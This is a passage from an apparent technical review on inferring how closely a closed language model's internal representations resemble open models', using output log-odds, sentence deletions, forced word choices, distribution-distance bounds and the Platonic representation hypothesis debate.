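The first entry of the activation is half the sum of the two log-odds, and the second entry is half the difference (the second log-odds minus the first). Someone who doesn't know the token vectors can't recover these exact entries, but two log-odds per sentence still determine the activations up to an invertible linear map.

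For a model of width 4,096, this requires 4,096 independent token pairs. The hosted models that Chlenski and colleagues queried returned only the 19 most likely tokens, which give at most 18 independent log-odds, and those 19 tokens change from one prompt to the next. Chlenski and colleagues estimate that approximating the inner products among 5,000 prompts to within 10 percent would take about 850 random directions.

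### Agreement on answers and on evidence

Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models on BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each about a short passage. They ran Llama 3.1-8B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5 themselves, and queried GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llama models through hosted services. Only the two GPT models and Gemini are closed, since anyone can download the larger Llama models too.

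For each question, they computed the log-odds of "true" against "false", adding up the probabilities of nine spellings of each word. They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured the change. If a deletion changes the final activation by $\Delta z$, the log-odds change by

$$\Delta\ell=\Delta z\cdot v=\lVert\Delta z\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\cos(\Delta z,v)$$

Deleting a sentence affects the answer only if it moves the activation along $v$, no matter how far the activation moves in other directions. Comparing these changes between two models shows whether they rely on the same sentences. The score is the squared correlation between the two models' values, and the table gives medians over pairs of models.

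| What the models agree on | All 55 pairs | Open with hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer | 0.718 | 0.669 |
| Effect of deleting a sentence | 0.451 | 0.404 |
| Effect of deleting a word | 0.168 | 0.130 |

Models from the same company weren't always the most alike. GPT-4o's log-odds agreed slightly better with those of Llama 3.3-70B (0.852) than with those of GPT-4.1 (0.838).

Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's deletion effects to find the score that two models could reach without responding to a sentence's content. They shuffled only among sentences with the same role and position in the prompt, the same correct answer and the same answers from both models. The median shuffled score was 0.175, and almost all of it came from deleting the question, which moves any model away from the answer it gave. Using only sentences from the passage lowered the shuffled score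 to 0.017 but the unshuffled score only to 0.404, so the models rely to some extent on the same evidence.

Random variation in the hosted services limits how strongly the results of two models can correlate. Two runs of GPT-4o gave deletion effects with a correlation of 0.953. The limit for any pair of models was at least 0.913, so noise explains very little of the disagreement between them. Hosted models also changed over time. Gemini gave identical results in five repeat runs, but these correlated at only 0.925 with results from about two months earlier.

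Missing tokens are a bigger problem than noise. When a model is nearly certain that the answer is "true", "false" may be missing from the list of likely tokens. Chlenski and colleagues left such cases out, which removed about a quarter of the data for pairs involving GPT-4.1. Filling in an extreme value instead lowered the median agreement between open and hosted models on sentence deletions from 0.404 to 0.165. An analyst should omit the missing cases and report how many there were, since the model was most confident in those cases.

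### How two correct models can seem more alike than they are

Pooling questions with different answers raises the agreement on log-odds. Suppose two models give log-odds that average 5 when the answer is true and −5 when it is false, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 2 and is unrelated between the models. With equal numbers of true and false answers, the covariance between the models is 25 and each model's variance is 25 + 4 = 29. The squared correlation is (25/29)², or 0.74. This is slightly above the observed median of 0.718, even though the two models agree only on the answers and not on which questions are easier.

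The real models do agree within each answer, but much less than the pooled figure suggests:

| Questions | Log-odds | Effect of deleting a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Answer is true | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Answer is false | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Answer is true and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Answer is false and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

When both models are right, they agree more about the evidence than about how confident to be, which reverses the pooled result. The reversal is partly due to the selection, because keeping only correct answers to true questions removes every negative log-odds, and a narrower range of values usually lowers a correlation. In their summary on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, Chlenski and colleagues omit this qualification and state more flatly that agreement on predictions overstates agreement on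 behavior.

Pooled log-odds are still a good way to choose among open models. Ranking the 55 pairs by agreement on log-odds gave nearly the same order as ranking them by agreement on deletions (rank correlation 0.94). Measuring log-odds takes only one query per question, whereas measuring deletions takes another query for every sentence.

Agreement on log-odds may also track the geometry of the last layer. Chlenski and colleagues report that it correlated closely with CKA across the ten pairs of open models. This is weak evidence, because the ten pairs come from only five models and the smallest Qwen model agreed poorly with all the others. For the changes that deletions cause, the relationship between CKA and log-odds was reversed.

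The models differed more in how they responded to changes in their instructions. The researchers replaced the system prompt with ten alternatives on 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. Average agreement on log-odds rose from 0.385 to 0.480, but agreement on how each new prompt shifted the log-odds averaged only 0.092. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, average agreement was 0.840 on the log-odds and 0.095 on the shifts. Two models can therefore have similar log-odds under one system prompt even if a new prompt shifts those log-odds differently.

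### High agreement on attention

The five open models' internals could also be compared. Their median agreement on how much attention each sentence received was 0.904, twice the figure for deletion effects. However, attention in one model explained almost none of the variation in another model's deletion effects (0.002), because attention has no sign to indicate which answer a sentence supports. It predicted the size of the effects a little better (0.20).

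The models also agreed on how far each deletion moved the final activation (0.843). Most of this agreement came from the layout of the prompt, because deleting an instruction moves every model's activation a long way. Shuffling among sentences with the same role and position still left an agreement of 0.681. Within passages alone, the agreement was 0.599, and shuffling reduced it to 0.046.

They agreed much less on how closely each movement lined up with $v$ (0.201). An analyst who compares only attention or the size of changes could therefore conclude that two models process a prompt alike even though they use its evidence differently.

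### When Qwen can explain GPT-4o

An average over all questions does not show when an open model is a good guide to a closed one. Chlenski and colleagues looked for these cases using Qwen 2.5-14B as the surrogate and GPT-4o as the target. For each question, they found the passage sentence whose deletion most weakened Qwen's own answer. They used the size of that effect to measure how much the answer depended on one sentence.

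They then checked whether the same sentence had the largest effect in both models. The two models matched on 82 percent of the questions in the third where Qwen depended most on a single sentence, and on 47 percent of the rest. For the top third, guessing would be right 29 percent of the time, and picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question would be right 63 percent of the time. Word matching could therefore explain much of the agreement, but not all of it.

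This selection needs no access to GPT-4o, so the analyst can decide in advance which of Qwen's explanations to rely on. Qwen's confidence can't replace it, because a model can be confident in an answer that doesn't depend on any one sentence. When the researchers ranked questions by the size of Qwen's log-odds, the top third matched no better than the rest for any of the six hosted models.

The method mostly works for answers that the passage states outright. Qwen answered "true" to more than four-fifths of the questions in the top third. A "false" answer often depends on what the passage leaves out, and deleting text can't reveal that. The surrogate also fails on errors that it doesn't share. When a hosted model was wrong and Qwen was right, they had the same top sentence only 40 to 49 percent of the time, even in the top third.

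Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, are more optimistic about explaining closed models with open ones. They use small models to explain larger ones, including GPT-4o, with two standard methods, LIME and SHAP. These methods remove different words from an input to make many variants, 1,000 in this study, and fit a simple model that predicts the answer from the words that remain. The small models' explanations reached over 90 percent of the fidelity of those made by querying the large model directly.

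This doesn't contradict the lower correlations on BoolQ, because the scores measure different things. Liu, Yu and colleagues count how often an explanation predicts the large model's answer to a changed input. If most changes don't alter the answer, an explanation can do well without getting the size of each word's effect right. They also use only inputs on which both models give the same answer, and they reject a small model unless a statistical test shows that its explanations average at least 90 percent of the fidelity of direct ones. This screening is sensible, but the headline figure partly depends on it.

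### Why nearly identical probabilities aren't enough

Suppose an outsider could see the probability of every token and found that two models matched exactly. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, set out what this would imply about the activations. They study models that compute probabilities as

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}$$

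where $f(x)$ is the final activation for input $x$ and $g(y)$ is the vector for token $y$. Ordinary language models have this form.

The result depends on a diversity condition. For a model of width $d$, there must be $d$ tokens whose vectors are linearly independent after subtracting the vector of a reference token $y_0$, and $d$ inputs whose activations are linearly independent after subtracting the activation of a reference input. This requires more tokens than dimensions, which language models usually have. GPT-2, for instance, has about 50,000 tokens and a width of at most a few thousand.

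The proof extends the toy example with two log-odds. Put the $d$ token differences $g(y)-g(y_0)$ into the columns of a matrix $L$, so that $L^{\top}f(x)$ is a list of $d$ log-odds. If a second model has the same probabilities, it has the same log-odds, so $L^{\top}f(x)=L'^{\top}f'(x)$ for every input. The diversity condition makes $L$ invertible, and therefore

$$f(x)=L^{-\top}L'^{\top}f'(x)$$

The same matrix connects the two models' activations for every input. CCA would give such models a perfect score, but CKA might not.

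Real models never match exactly, and the conclusion fails once the match is only close. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for one input is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p'(y\mid x)}$$

and which the researchers average over inputs. Each token's term has its probability as a weight, so very unlikely tokens contribute almost nothing. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have a KL divergence as small as one likes and activations that are far from any linear relationship.

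Their construction permutes the labels. A small version has four labels and a width of two:

| Label | Direction in the first model | Direction in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Truck | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Ship | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

In each model, the activation of a picture points in the direction for its label, such as cat. Each label's token vector points in the same direction as that label's activations and has length $\rho$. The second model swaps the dog and truck directions for both activations and token vectors, so both models give the right label the same probability.

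No linear map connects the two sets of activations. In the first model, the activations for truck and cat are exact opposites. A linear map would keep them opposite, but in the second model they are at right angles. Linear CKA is 0.5, which is below the average of 0.67 for random matchings of these four points.

The models' probabilities differ only in how they divide what is left among the wrong labels. As $\rho$ grows, there is less left to divide:

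| Length $\rho$ | Probability of the right label | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.00045 |

The activations are the same in every row. At $\rho$ = 10, the models seem almost identical if one compares only the likely labels. But for a cat picture, the log-odds of dog against truck are 10 in the first model and −10 in the second, and across the four labels these log-odds have a correlation of zero. Nielsen and colleagues ran a similar simulation in which the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 while the average canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

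They also found a milder case in trained networks. Two copies of an image classifier with two-dimensional activations had almost equal test losses, but one placed trucks between cars and ships and the other placed them between cars and horses. The networks' average canonical correlation was 0.55. But the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their outputs weren't close, and two dimensions leave little room for ten labels. The experiment shows that networks with almost equal test losses can have different representations, but not how often this happens when models' outputs closely match.

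### Stricter distances between outputs

The implication from outputs to activations returns if the distance gives unlikely tokens as much weight as likely ones. Nielsen and colleagues take each token's log-odds against the reference token, divide them by their standard deviation over inputs, $\psi_y$, and subtract the second model's version:

$$\epsilon_y(x)=\frac{\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y_0\mid x)}{\psi_y}-\frac{\log p'(y\mid x)-\log p'(y_0\mid x)}{\psi'_y}$$

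If this difference is the same for every input for enough tokens, a linear map plus a fixed shift takes one model's activations to the other's. The distance is built from the standard deviations of such differences and uses the largest value over tokens, so a single rare token can make it large. It also includes the same calculation with inputs and tokens swapped, and two terms with small weights for differences in spread. In the simulation where the KL divergence fell almost to zero, this distance stayed at about 1.32.

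If the distance between two models' output distributions is at most $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity of their representations is provably at most $2d\epsilon$, where $d$ is the representation width. Dissimilarity is measured with a method related to CCA and equals 0 for a perfect match. The guarantee is informative only if $2d\epsilon$ is below 1, so a width of 4,096 requires $\epsilon$ to be below about 0.00012. The guarantee also requires probabilities for all tokens except one.

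*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) replaces this with a simpler distance. A logit is the raw score $f(x)\cdot g(y)$ of a token before the model turns scores into probabilities. The squared logit distance is the sum of squared differences between two models' centered logits, averaged over inputs. A small logit distance guarantees a high average canonical correlation, provided the logits vary enough in every direction. In the four-label example with $\rho$ = 10, the squared distance is 200, although the KL divergence is 0.00045.

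A small KL divergence does limit the logit distance if no token's probability ever falls below some $\tau$:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\text{KL}}$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is useless in practice. Both theories also cover only the last layer and assume that the two models have the same width and vocabulary size, which is rarely true of a closed and an open model.

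These results suggest that unlikely tokens, which services leave out, are the most useful for comparing activations. In experiments with synthetic data and images, training a student model to match its teacher's logits preserved more of the teacher's linear structure than training it to minimize KL divergence did. So even if an open model is trained to imitate a closed model's likely answers and does so closely, its activations may differ.

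### A similarity matrix from word choices

With text alone, an analyst can build a dissimilarity matrix from many small choices that the model makes. Schiekiera and colleagues tested this on the eight open chat models and 5,000 nouns from their study of context, so they could compare the matrix with the models' activations.

In the forced-choice task, the model received a cue noun and 16 candidate nouns and had to pick the two candidates most closely related to the cue. For each cue, the researchers shuffled the other 4,999 nouns and split them into 313 groups, so each was a candidate exactly once. With one trial per group, that made about 1.57 million trials per model.

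In the free-association task, the model received only the cue and produced five related words. The researchers repeated this 126 times per cue, which gave about as many responses as forced choice. The two tasks together took more than 17.5 million trials.

The steps from choices to a similarity matrix are the same for both tasks:

1. Make a table with a row for each cue and a column for each response, and count how often the model gave each response to each cue.
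2. Give less weight to responses that are common for all cues. The weight, called positive pointwise mutual information, is

$$\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}\right)$$

   where $P(i,j)$ is the share of all responses that pair cue $i$ with response $j$, and $P(i)$ and $P(j)$ are the shares that involve each.
3. Compute the cosine between every pair of rows.

In the forced-choice task, if no trial fails, the weight of a chosen word is $\log(5{,}000/c)$, where $c$ is the number of cues for which the model chose it. A word chosen for 50 cues has a weight of 4.6, and one chosen for 2,500 has a weight of 0.7. Two cues end up close together if the model tends to choose the same distinctive words for both, so the model never has to rate their similarity on a scale.

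Schiekiera and colleagues then used RSA to compare this matrix with the one from the same model's activations. They did the same with fixed word vectors, an older text encoder and the average of the other seven models' activations. These are averages over models, layers and four ways of presenting the noun:

| Compared with a model's activations | Mean RSA |
|---|---|
| Activations of the other seven models | 0.74 |
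| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText word vectors | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT, a text encoder | 0.11 |

Forced choices recover much of the geometry from short text answers alone. Agreement on close neighbors was lower. On average, a word's five nearest neighbors in the forced-choice matrix included one of its five nearest in the activations, an overlap of 0.20 compared with 0.001 by chance. Free association did almost as well on this measure, at 0.18, so it is worse than forced choice mainly at recovering the broader layout.

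The score also depends on the activations chosen for comparison. It averaged 0.46 when the noun appeared in the task's instructions and 0.35 when the researchers averaged its activations over 50 ordinary sentences. The best match was about 30 percent of the way through the network with the instructions and about 72 percent with the ordinary sentences, so a matrix of word choices doesn't correspond to any fixed layer.

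### Why forced choice worked better

In 126 runs of free association, a model gave on average only about 22 different responses to a cue, from a possible vocabulary of thousands. Most pairs of cues share few or none of these responses, so their cosine similarity is close to zero whether the cues are somewhat related or unrelated.

A full set of forced choices gives each cue 626 different chosen words from the same list of 5,000. Two unrelated cues share about 78 of them by chance, so the analyst can measure small departures from that number. The model must also choose when none of the 16 candidates is closely related to the cue, and those choices contain information about weak relationships that free association rarely produces.

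The gap was widest for abstract nouns. Forced choice led by about 0.30 in RSA for words about thoughts, attributes and feelings, but by only 0.13 for plants, animals and food.

### Predicting words left out of the fit

Most of what forced choices recover might be knowledge of English that all the models share. To check, Schiekiera and colleagues fitted a regression on pairs from 80 percent of the nouns to predict how similar two nouns are in a model's activations, then tested it on pairs from the other 20 percent.

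With FastText, BERT and the other seven models as predictors, the regression explained 56.9 percent of the variation. Adding both sets of the model's own responses raised this to 58.7 percent. Nearly all of the gain came from forced choice, although the researchers report 2.2 points for it alone, which is more than the 1.8-point difference between those totals. The largest gain was 15.9 points, for Gemma 2-9B with activations averaged over sentences.

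The choices therefore contain some information specific to the model, but on average they add little to what other models' activations already provide. This matters for a closed model because the analyst usually wants to know how it differs from open ones.

### Running the test on a closed model

Schiekiera and colleagues point out that their forced-choice protocol could in principle be used on closed models. With a set of 500 nouns, the other 499 nouns are split into 32 groups of 15 or 16 for each cue, so a full run takes 500 × 32 = 16,000 trials. Asking the model to rate every pair directly would take 124,750 questions.

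If each prompt has about 300 tokens and each answer about 10, the run uses 4.8 million input tokens and 160,000 output tokens. It would cost about $14 at the GPT-4o prices listed by Liu, Yu and colleagues, which are $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The full set of 5,000 nouns would need almost 100 times as many trials and cost about $1,300.

The smaller matrix is also noisier. Each cue has 64 chosen words, and two unrelated cues share about eight of them by chance, give or take two or three, which is a relative error of about 30 percent, compared with 10 percent for 5,000 nouns. Repeating the run with new shuffles helps, because each noun then appears with different candidates.

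Some trials will fail. The open models followed the instructions 85 percent of the time at first and 96 percent after corrections and retries, but one began at only 62 percent. The analyst should apply the same retry rules to both models and report the failures.

Using the matrix as evidence about a closed model's activations requires several assumptions:

- **The link between choices and activations holds for the closed model.** Schiekiera and colleagues measured it only in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and nobody outside the company can check it on a much larger one.
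- **The answer reflects how the model represents the words.** A model that reasons before answering may compare the candidates step by step, and its choice then depends on text the analyst may not see. Turning reasoning off, where the service allows it, makes the two models' tasks more alike.
- **The usual conditions hold too.** The service has to use the same model and hidden instructions throughout, and the nouns have to represent the inputs of interest.

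Even when these assumptions hold, the similarity of two models' choices only loosely constrains the similarity of their activations. Suppose two models make exactly the same choices, and in each model the RSA between choices and activations is 0.43. The correlation between the two models' activation matrices could then be anything from −0.63 to 1. Real language models are unlikely to be near the bottom of that range, but the matching choices don't rule it out.

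Including open models whose activations are available makes the comparison more informative. If the closed model's choices match an open model's activations about as well as the open model's own choices do, the two models are hard to distinguish with this test. If several unrelated open models meet this standard equally well, the result reflects what language models have in common and gives no reason to prefer one of them as a surrogate.

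## What convergence among open models implies for closed ones

Outsiders can't compare a closed model's activations with an open model's, but they can compare open models with each other. If capable open models all end up with similar representations, a closed one probably has them too. This inference depends on how similar the open models' representations are, and on whether a closed model's size, training data or later training would make its representations different.

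### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow larger and learn more tasks, even if they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects. Images and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that capable models arrive at the same description of the reality behind them.

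The evidence for convergence comes mainly from nearest-neighbor overlap. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. Huh and colleagues also gave Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbors matched those of the vision models, although the language models had learned only from text.

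But the overlap reached only 0.16, so on average a caption and its image shared fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbors. With 1,024 pairs, chance would give 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with major differences left to explain.

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general training leaves less room for models to differ. If there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to get close to it. Deep networks also tend toward simple solutions, a bias that Huh and colleagues think grows with size.

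They work out an idealized case in which the world is a series of events and a model learns to tell whether two observations, $a$ and $b$, occurred close together in time. Under mild conditions, the best representation $f$ satisfies

$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the two occur close together and $c$ is a constant. If lightning and thunder occur together 20 times as often as they would by chance, their inner product is $\log 20$, or about 3, plus the constant. When every event has exactly one image and one caption, these probabilities are the same for images as for captions. The two models then have the same Gram matrix, apart from the constant.

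Real captions leave out much of what an image shows. Huh and colleagues expect these omissions to limit the match, and they found that more detailed captions improved it. They also acknowledge that models may be alike partly because researchers share preferences and hardware, and that systems built for one narrow task may not converge.

Some critics accept that models have similar representations but reject the claim that those representations converge on reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a probability distribution over events isn't a representation, so representations can't converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity measures based on covariance can't determine what a representation is about. These objections matter little for inferences about a closed model, because those inferences require only that models resemble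 each other.

### Whether models learn the same features

A related claim, the universality of features, is that different models learn the same individual features, such as a direction for elephants. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) connects the two claims. Both assume that a hidden set of variables generates all the data and that training recovers those variables. Universality of features adds the assumption that only a few variables are active at once, which sparse autoencoders also assume.

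Murphy and Brostow give recent evidence for universality. They fitted a rotation between two open language models using the directions that promote each of 6,000 words, then used it to map the directions for 300 other words from the first model to the second. When added to the second model's activations, the rotated directions had 92 percent of the effect of directions mapped by an unrestricted linear map.

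The method also worked between text and images. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the elephant and dog directions in a text-only Llama model, rotated it, and added it to the image activations of a model that answers questions about pictures. That model then called a dog an elephant. The method could also steer image classifiers that had never received text in training.

These results cover common words that are single tokens in every model's vocabulary. The 92 percent figure compares two fitted maps with each other, so it does not measure how close either map comes to the receiving model's own direction for the word.

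Cárdenas Piepereit found less agreement when he transferred activations among four language models. Associated concepts formed robust clusters in three of the models, but synonyms that look different did so only in Mistral. He suggests that convergence is real but depends on the architecture, and that for most of these models it reflects which words occur together in the training text. He treats this as an open question, and four models are too few to settle it.

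The models in Huh and colleagues' idealized case also converge on co-occurrence, so the result counts mainly against the stronger claim that models share meanings whatever their training text. It still matters for closed models because, if similarity comes from word statistics, it depends on how much the closed model's training text resembles that of the open ones.

### The calibrated re-analysis

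Gröger and colleagues repeated the image and caption comparison with 1,024 pairs and 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model. For each combination, they took the highest score over all pairs of layers and calibrated it against shuffled captions. They then correlated the scores with the language models' ability:

| Measure | Correlation with ability, uncalibrated | Correlation with ability, calibrated |
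|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbor overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Much of the apparent convergence in overall geometry came from larger models having more layers and wider activations. The trend in neighbor overlap remained after calibration, but a version of CKA that gives weight only to close neighbors showed no alignment. The models' representations are therefore increasingly similar in which captions are close together, but not in how close those captions are.

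Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which holds that models converge on shared local neighborhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. Sharing neighbors is a weaker condition than sharing geometry, because two models can have the same neighbors and still differ in geometry.

The 204 combinations reuse the same 12 language models. If the real sample size is 12, a rough 95 percent interval for the correlation of 0.45 runs from −0.17 to 0.81. The data are too few to rule out a substantial trend in overall geometry.

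### Why near neighbors can agree less

Wu and Khosla seem to find the opposite. Their open language models agree well on overall geometry and poorly on local neighborhoods. They use neighborhood-weighted RSA, which works as follows:

1. Rank all pairs of sentences by distance, separately in each model.
2. Give each pair a weight $W_{ij}$. In the simplest version, the weight is 1 if either sentence is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbors in at least one model, and 0 otherwise.
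3. Correlate the two models' ranks using these weights:

$$\frac{\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,\tilde u_{ij}\,\tilde v_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,\tilde u_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,\tilde v_{ij}^2}}$$

Here $\tilde u_{ij}$ and $\tilde v_{ij}$ are the pair's ranks in the two models, each minus its weighted average. With every pair included, the score is ordinary Spearman RSA.

On sentences from the web, the score was about 0.10 when each neighborhood held 0.5 percent of the sentences, 0.31 at 20 percent, and 0.53 for all pairs.

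Gröger and colleagues test whether similarity between language and vision models rises with ability, while Wu and Khosla measure how much pairs of language models agree locally and overall, whatever their ability. Suppose weak, medium and strong models had local scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, and all had an overall score of 0.53. Overall agreement would be higher at every level of ability, but only local agreement would rise with ability.

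Neighbor overlap depends only on which inputs are nearest, while neighborhood-weighted RSA depends on the order of the distances. Models could agree on a sentence's ten nearest neighbors but disagree on their order. This fits Gröger and colleagues' finding that models agree on neighbors but not on local distances.

The gap between 0.10 and 0.53 also overstates the difference, because the two scores have different chance baselines. If two models were unrelated, about half the pairs in very small neighborhoods would be close in the first model and at a random distance in the second, and the rest would be the reverse. Selecting pairs this way would by itself produce a correlation of about −0.6, so 0.10 is far above chance. Wu and Khosla avoided this bias by using weights that decline smoothly with distance in both models, and they found the same pattern. The local weakness therefore seems real,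 although a narrow range of distances also tends to lower a correlation.

A "local" neighborhood can also be quite broad. The ten nearest of 1,024 captions make up about 1 percent of the set, and the closest neighbor of a caption about a particular car may be about some other vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbors in much larger collections. With ten neighbors, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbors grew in proportion to the collection.

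Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. On this reading, the local agreement that survives calibration is coarse. Agreement between models for the same medium remained stable as the collection grew, even with a fixed number of neighbors. This result is more encouraging for a comparison of two language models.

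### Links, distances and the search over layers

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) argues that comparing neighbor overlap with CKA mixes up two questions: whether a measure covers nearby inputs or the whole set, and whether it depends on which inputs are linked or on the distances between them.

They separate these questions with the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the inputs using links with the smallest total length. In the toy example, the tree links the cat sentence to the dog sentence (1.41) and the dog sentence to the one about interest rates (4.47), and leaves out the longest distance (5.10). The score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees.

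After calibration, tree overlap generally rose with model size, as neighbor overlap did. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 combinations of models. You and colleagues then reduced the weight of shared links whose lengths differed:

$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lvert\log D_A-\log D_B\rvert}{\tau}\right)$$

$D_A$ and $D_B$ are the link's rescaled lengths in the two models, and $\tau$ is the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.1, a link whose lengths differ by 10 percent counts for about 0.39.

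| Tolerance $\tau$ | Neighbor overlap that remains | Tree overlap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

All three rows are consistent with an average mismatch of roughly 15 to 20 percent, provided that small mismatches are more common than large ones, so the last row is not as bad as it looks. More importantly, stricter tolerances also flattened the trend with model size. You et al. conclude that models converge on which inputs are linked, both locally and across the whole set, but much less on the distances between them.

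In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute the claim about the whole set. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbor, and these links made up about 88 percent of the links that the models' trees shared. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures the same thing as neighbor overlap with $k=1$. The trees shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but this overlap had no established trend with model size.

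Shi and colleagues also offer a partial defense of the Platonic hypothesis. They show that Gröger and colleagues' calibration can itself remove a trend in CKA, because the highest score from shuffled inputs may come from a different layer than the highest real score. Suppose a language model has two layers:

| | Real score | Critical value |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Layer 2 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
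| Highest | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Calibrating the highest score gives (0.50 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 0.17. Layer 1 alone would give 0.44. Layer 2 has a high critical value because its activations vary in many directions. If larger models are more likely to have such a layer, calibration lowers their scores more.

Among the LLaMA-1 models, calibration changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from features of the individual models. Neither figure is precise, because there are only four LLaMA-1 models. When they instead compared fixed layers, at mid-depth or at the end of the network, the calibrated CKA trend kept its original direction. They conclude that convergence in overall geometry remains an open question. Shuffling the whole search over layers still protects against false matches, but it can distort comparisons between models of different sizes.

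*Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025), which shares two authors with the original paper, argues that the overlap between text and images is low because reading a caption once brings out too little of what a language model represents. Averaging Qwen3 models' representations over the text they went on to write raised their overlap with a vision model. Instructing the largest model to imagine seeing the scene raised the overlap further, while instructing it to imagine hearing the scene moved its representations toward those of an audio model instead.

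### From open models to a closed one

The inference about closed models starts from agreement among open ones. Wu and Khosla's work on sentences and Murphy and Brostow's work on word directions both give good evidence that open models share a broad geometry. The evidence that they agree on fine distinctions is weaker, and some of the agreement persists even for made-up words.

These studies provide less independent evidence than the number of model pairs suggests. Murphy and Brostow's 207 pairs come from only five model families, and developers of open models often use similar architectures and train on similar public web text. If the similarity comes from shared architecture and data, a closed model should resemble open ones only to the extent that it shares them too.

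#### A larger model trained on undisclosed data

The evidence on size comes from open models. Murphy and Brostow, whose largest model has 32 billion parameters, found that similarity rose with size up to about one billion parameters and then leveled off. If the plateau continues beyond 32 billion, a larger closed model should resemble open models about as much as they resemble each other. Koepke and colleagues report that the rise in similarity between language and vision models also levels off for recent, stronger language models. These results give little reason to expect a frontier model to match open models especially well just because it is more capable.

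In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain how models could be similar without sharing any training text. They generated sentences in two artificial languages from trees of rules. The languages shared the upper rules, which represent abstract content, but had different lower rules and words. Each sentence in one language had a translation in the other with the same upper tree.

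They then trained a separate small transformer on each language. A sentence and its translation had similar neighbors in the two networks' middle layers, even though the languages shared no words. Similarity was higher when the languages shared more levels of rules. According to the theory, similarity also requires enough training data, because a network with too few examples learns only the lower rules, which differ between the languages.

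Two companies' collections of English text probably differ much less than these artificial languages do. The theory therefore gives some reason to expect similar representations of common subjects, even if the closed model's data are secret. It gives less reason to expect this when one model was trained on much more relevant data, such as private technical records or text in a language with little public data. But the networks had eight layers and the sentences had 16 tokens, so applying the theory to a frontier model is a long extrapolation.

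Direct evidence about closed models is limited to their outputs. GPT-4o's log-odds and the vectors from commercial embedding services agree fairly well with those of open models. This fits the hypothesis, but neither shows a closed chat model's internal layers.

#### Heavy post-training

Murphy and Brostow tested only base models, which are trained to predict text. Their results don't cover post-training, in which developers train a base model further to follow instructions, refuse some requests and solve problems.

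Schiekiera and colleagues' results are more relevant because their eight open chat models had all been through post-training, yet their noun similarities still matched closely (mean RSA 0.74). Post-training by different companies evidently leaves much of the geometry of common nouns in place. Comparisons of open models with their own base versions are less consistent, with published CKA scores from 0.816 to 0.993.

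Further training can also move a model away from the others. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, a vision model trained with captions, became less similar to language models after additional training on image classification. Post-training may change a model's representations of the inputs it targets, such as dangerous requests, more than its representations of ordinary nouns, and auditors often care about those targeted inputs. None of these studies isolates the effect of a reinforcement-learning run as large as those behind current frontier models.

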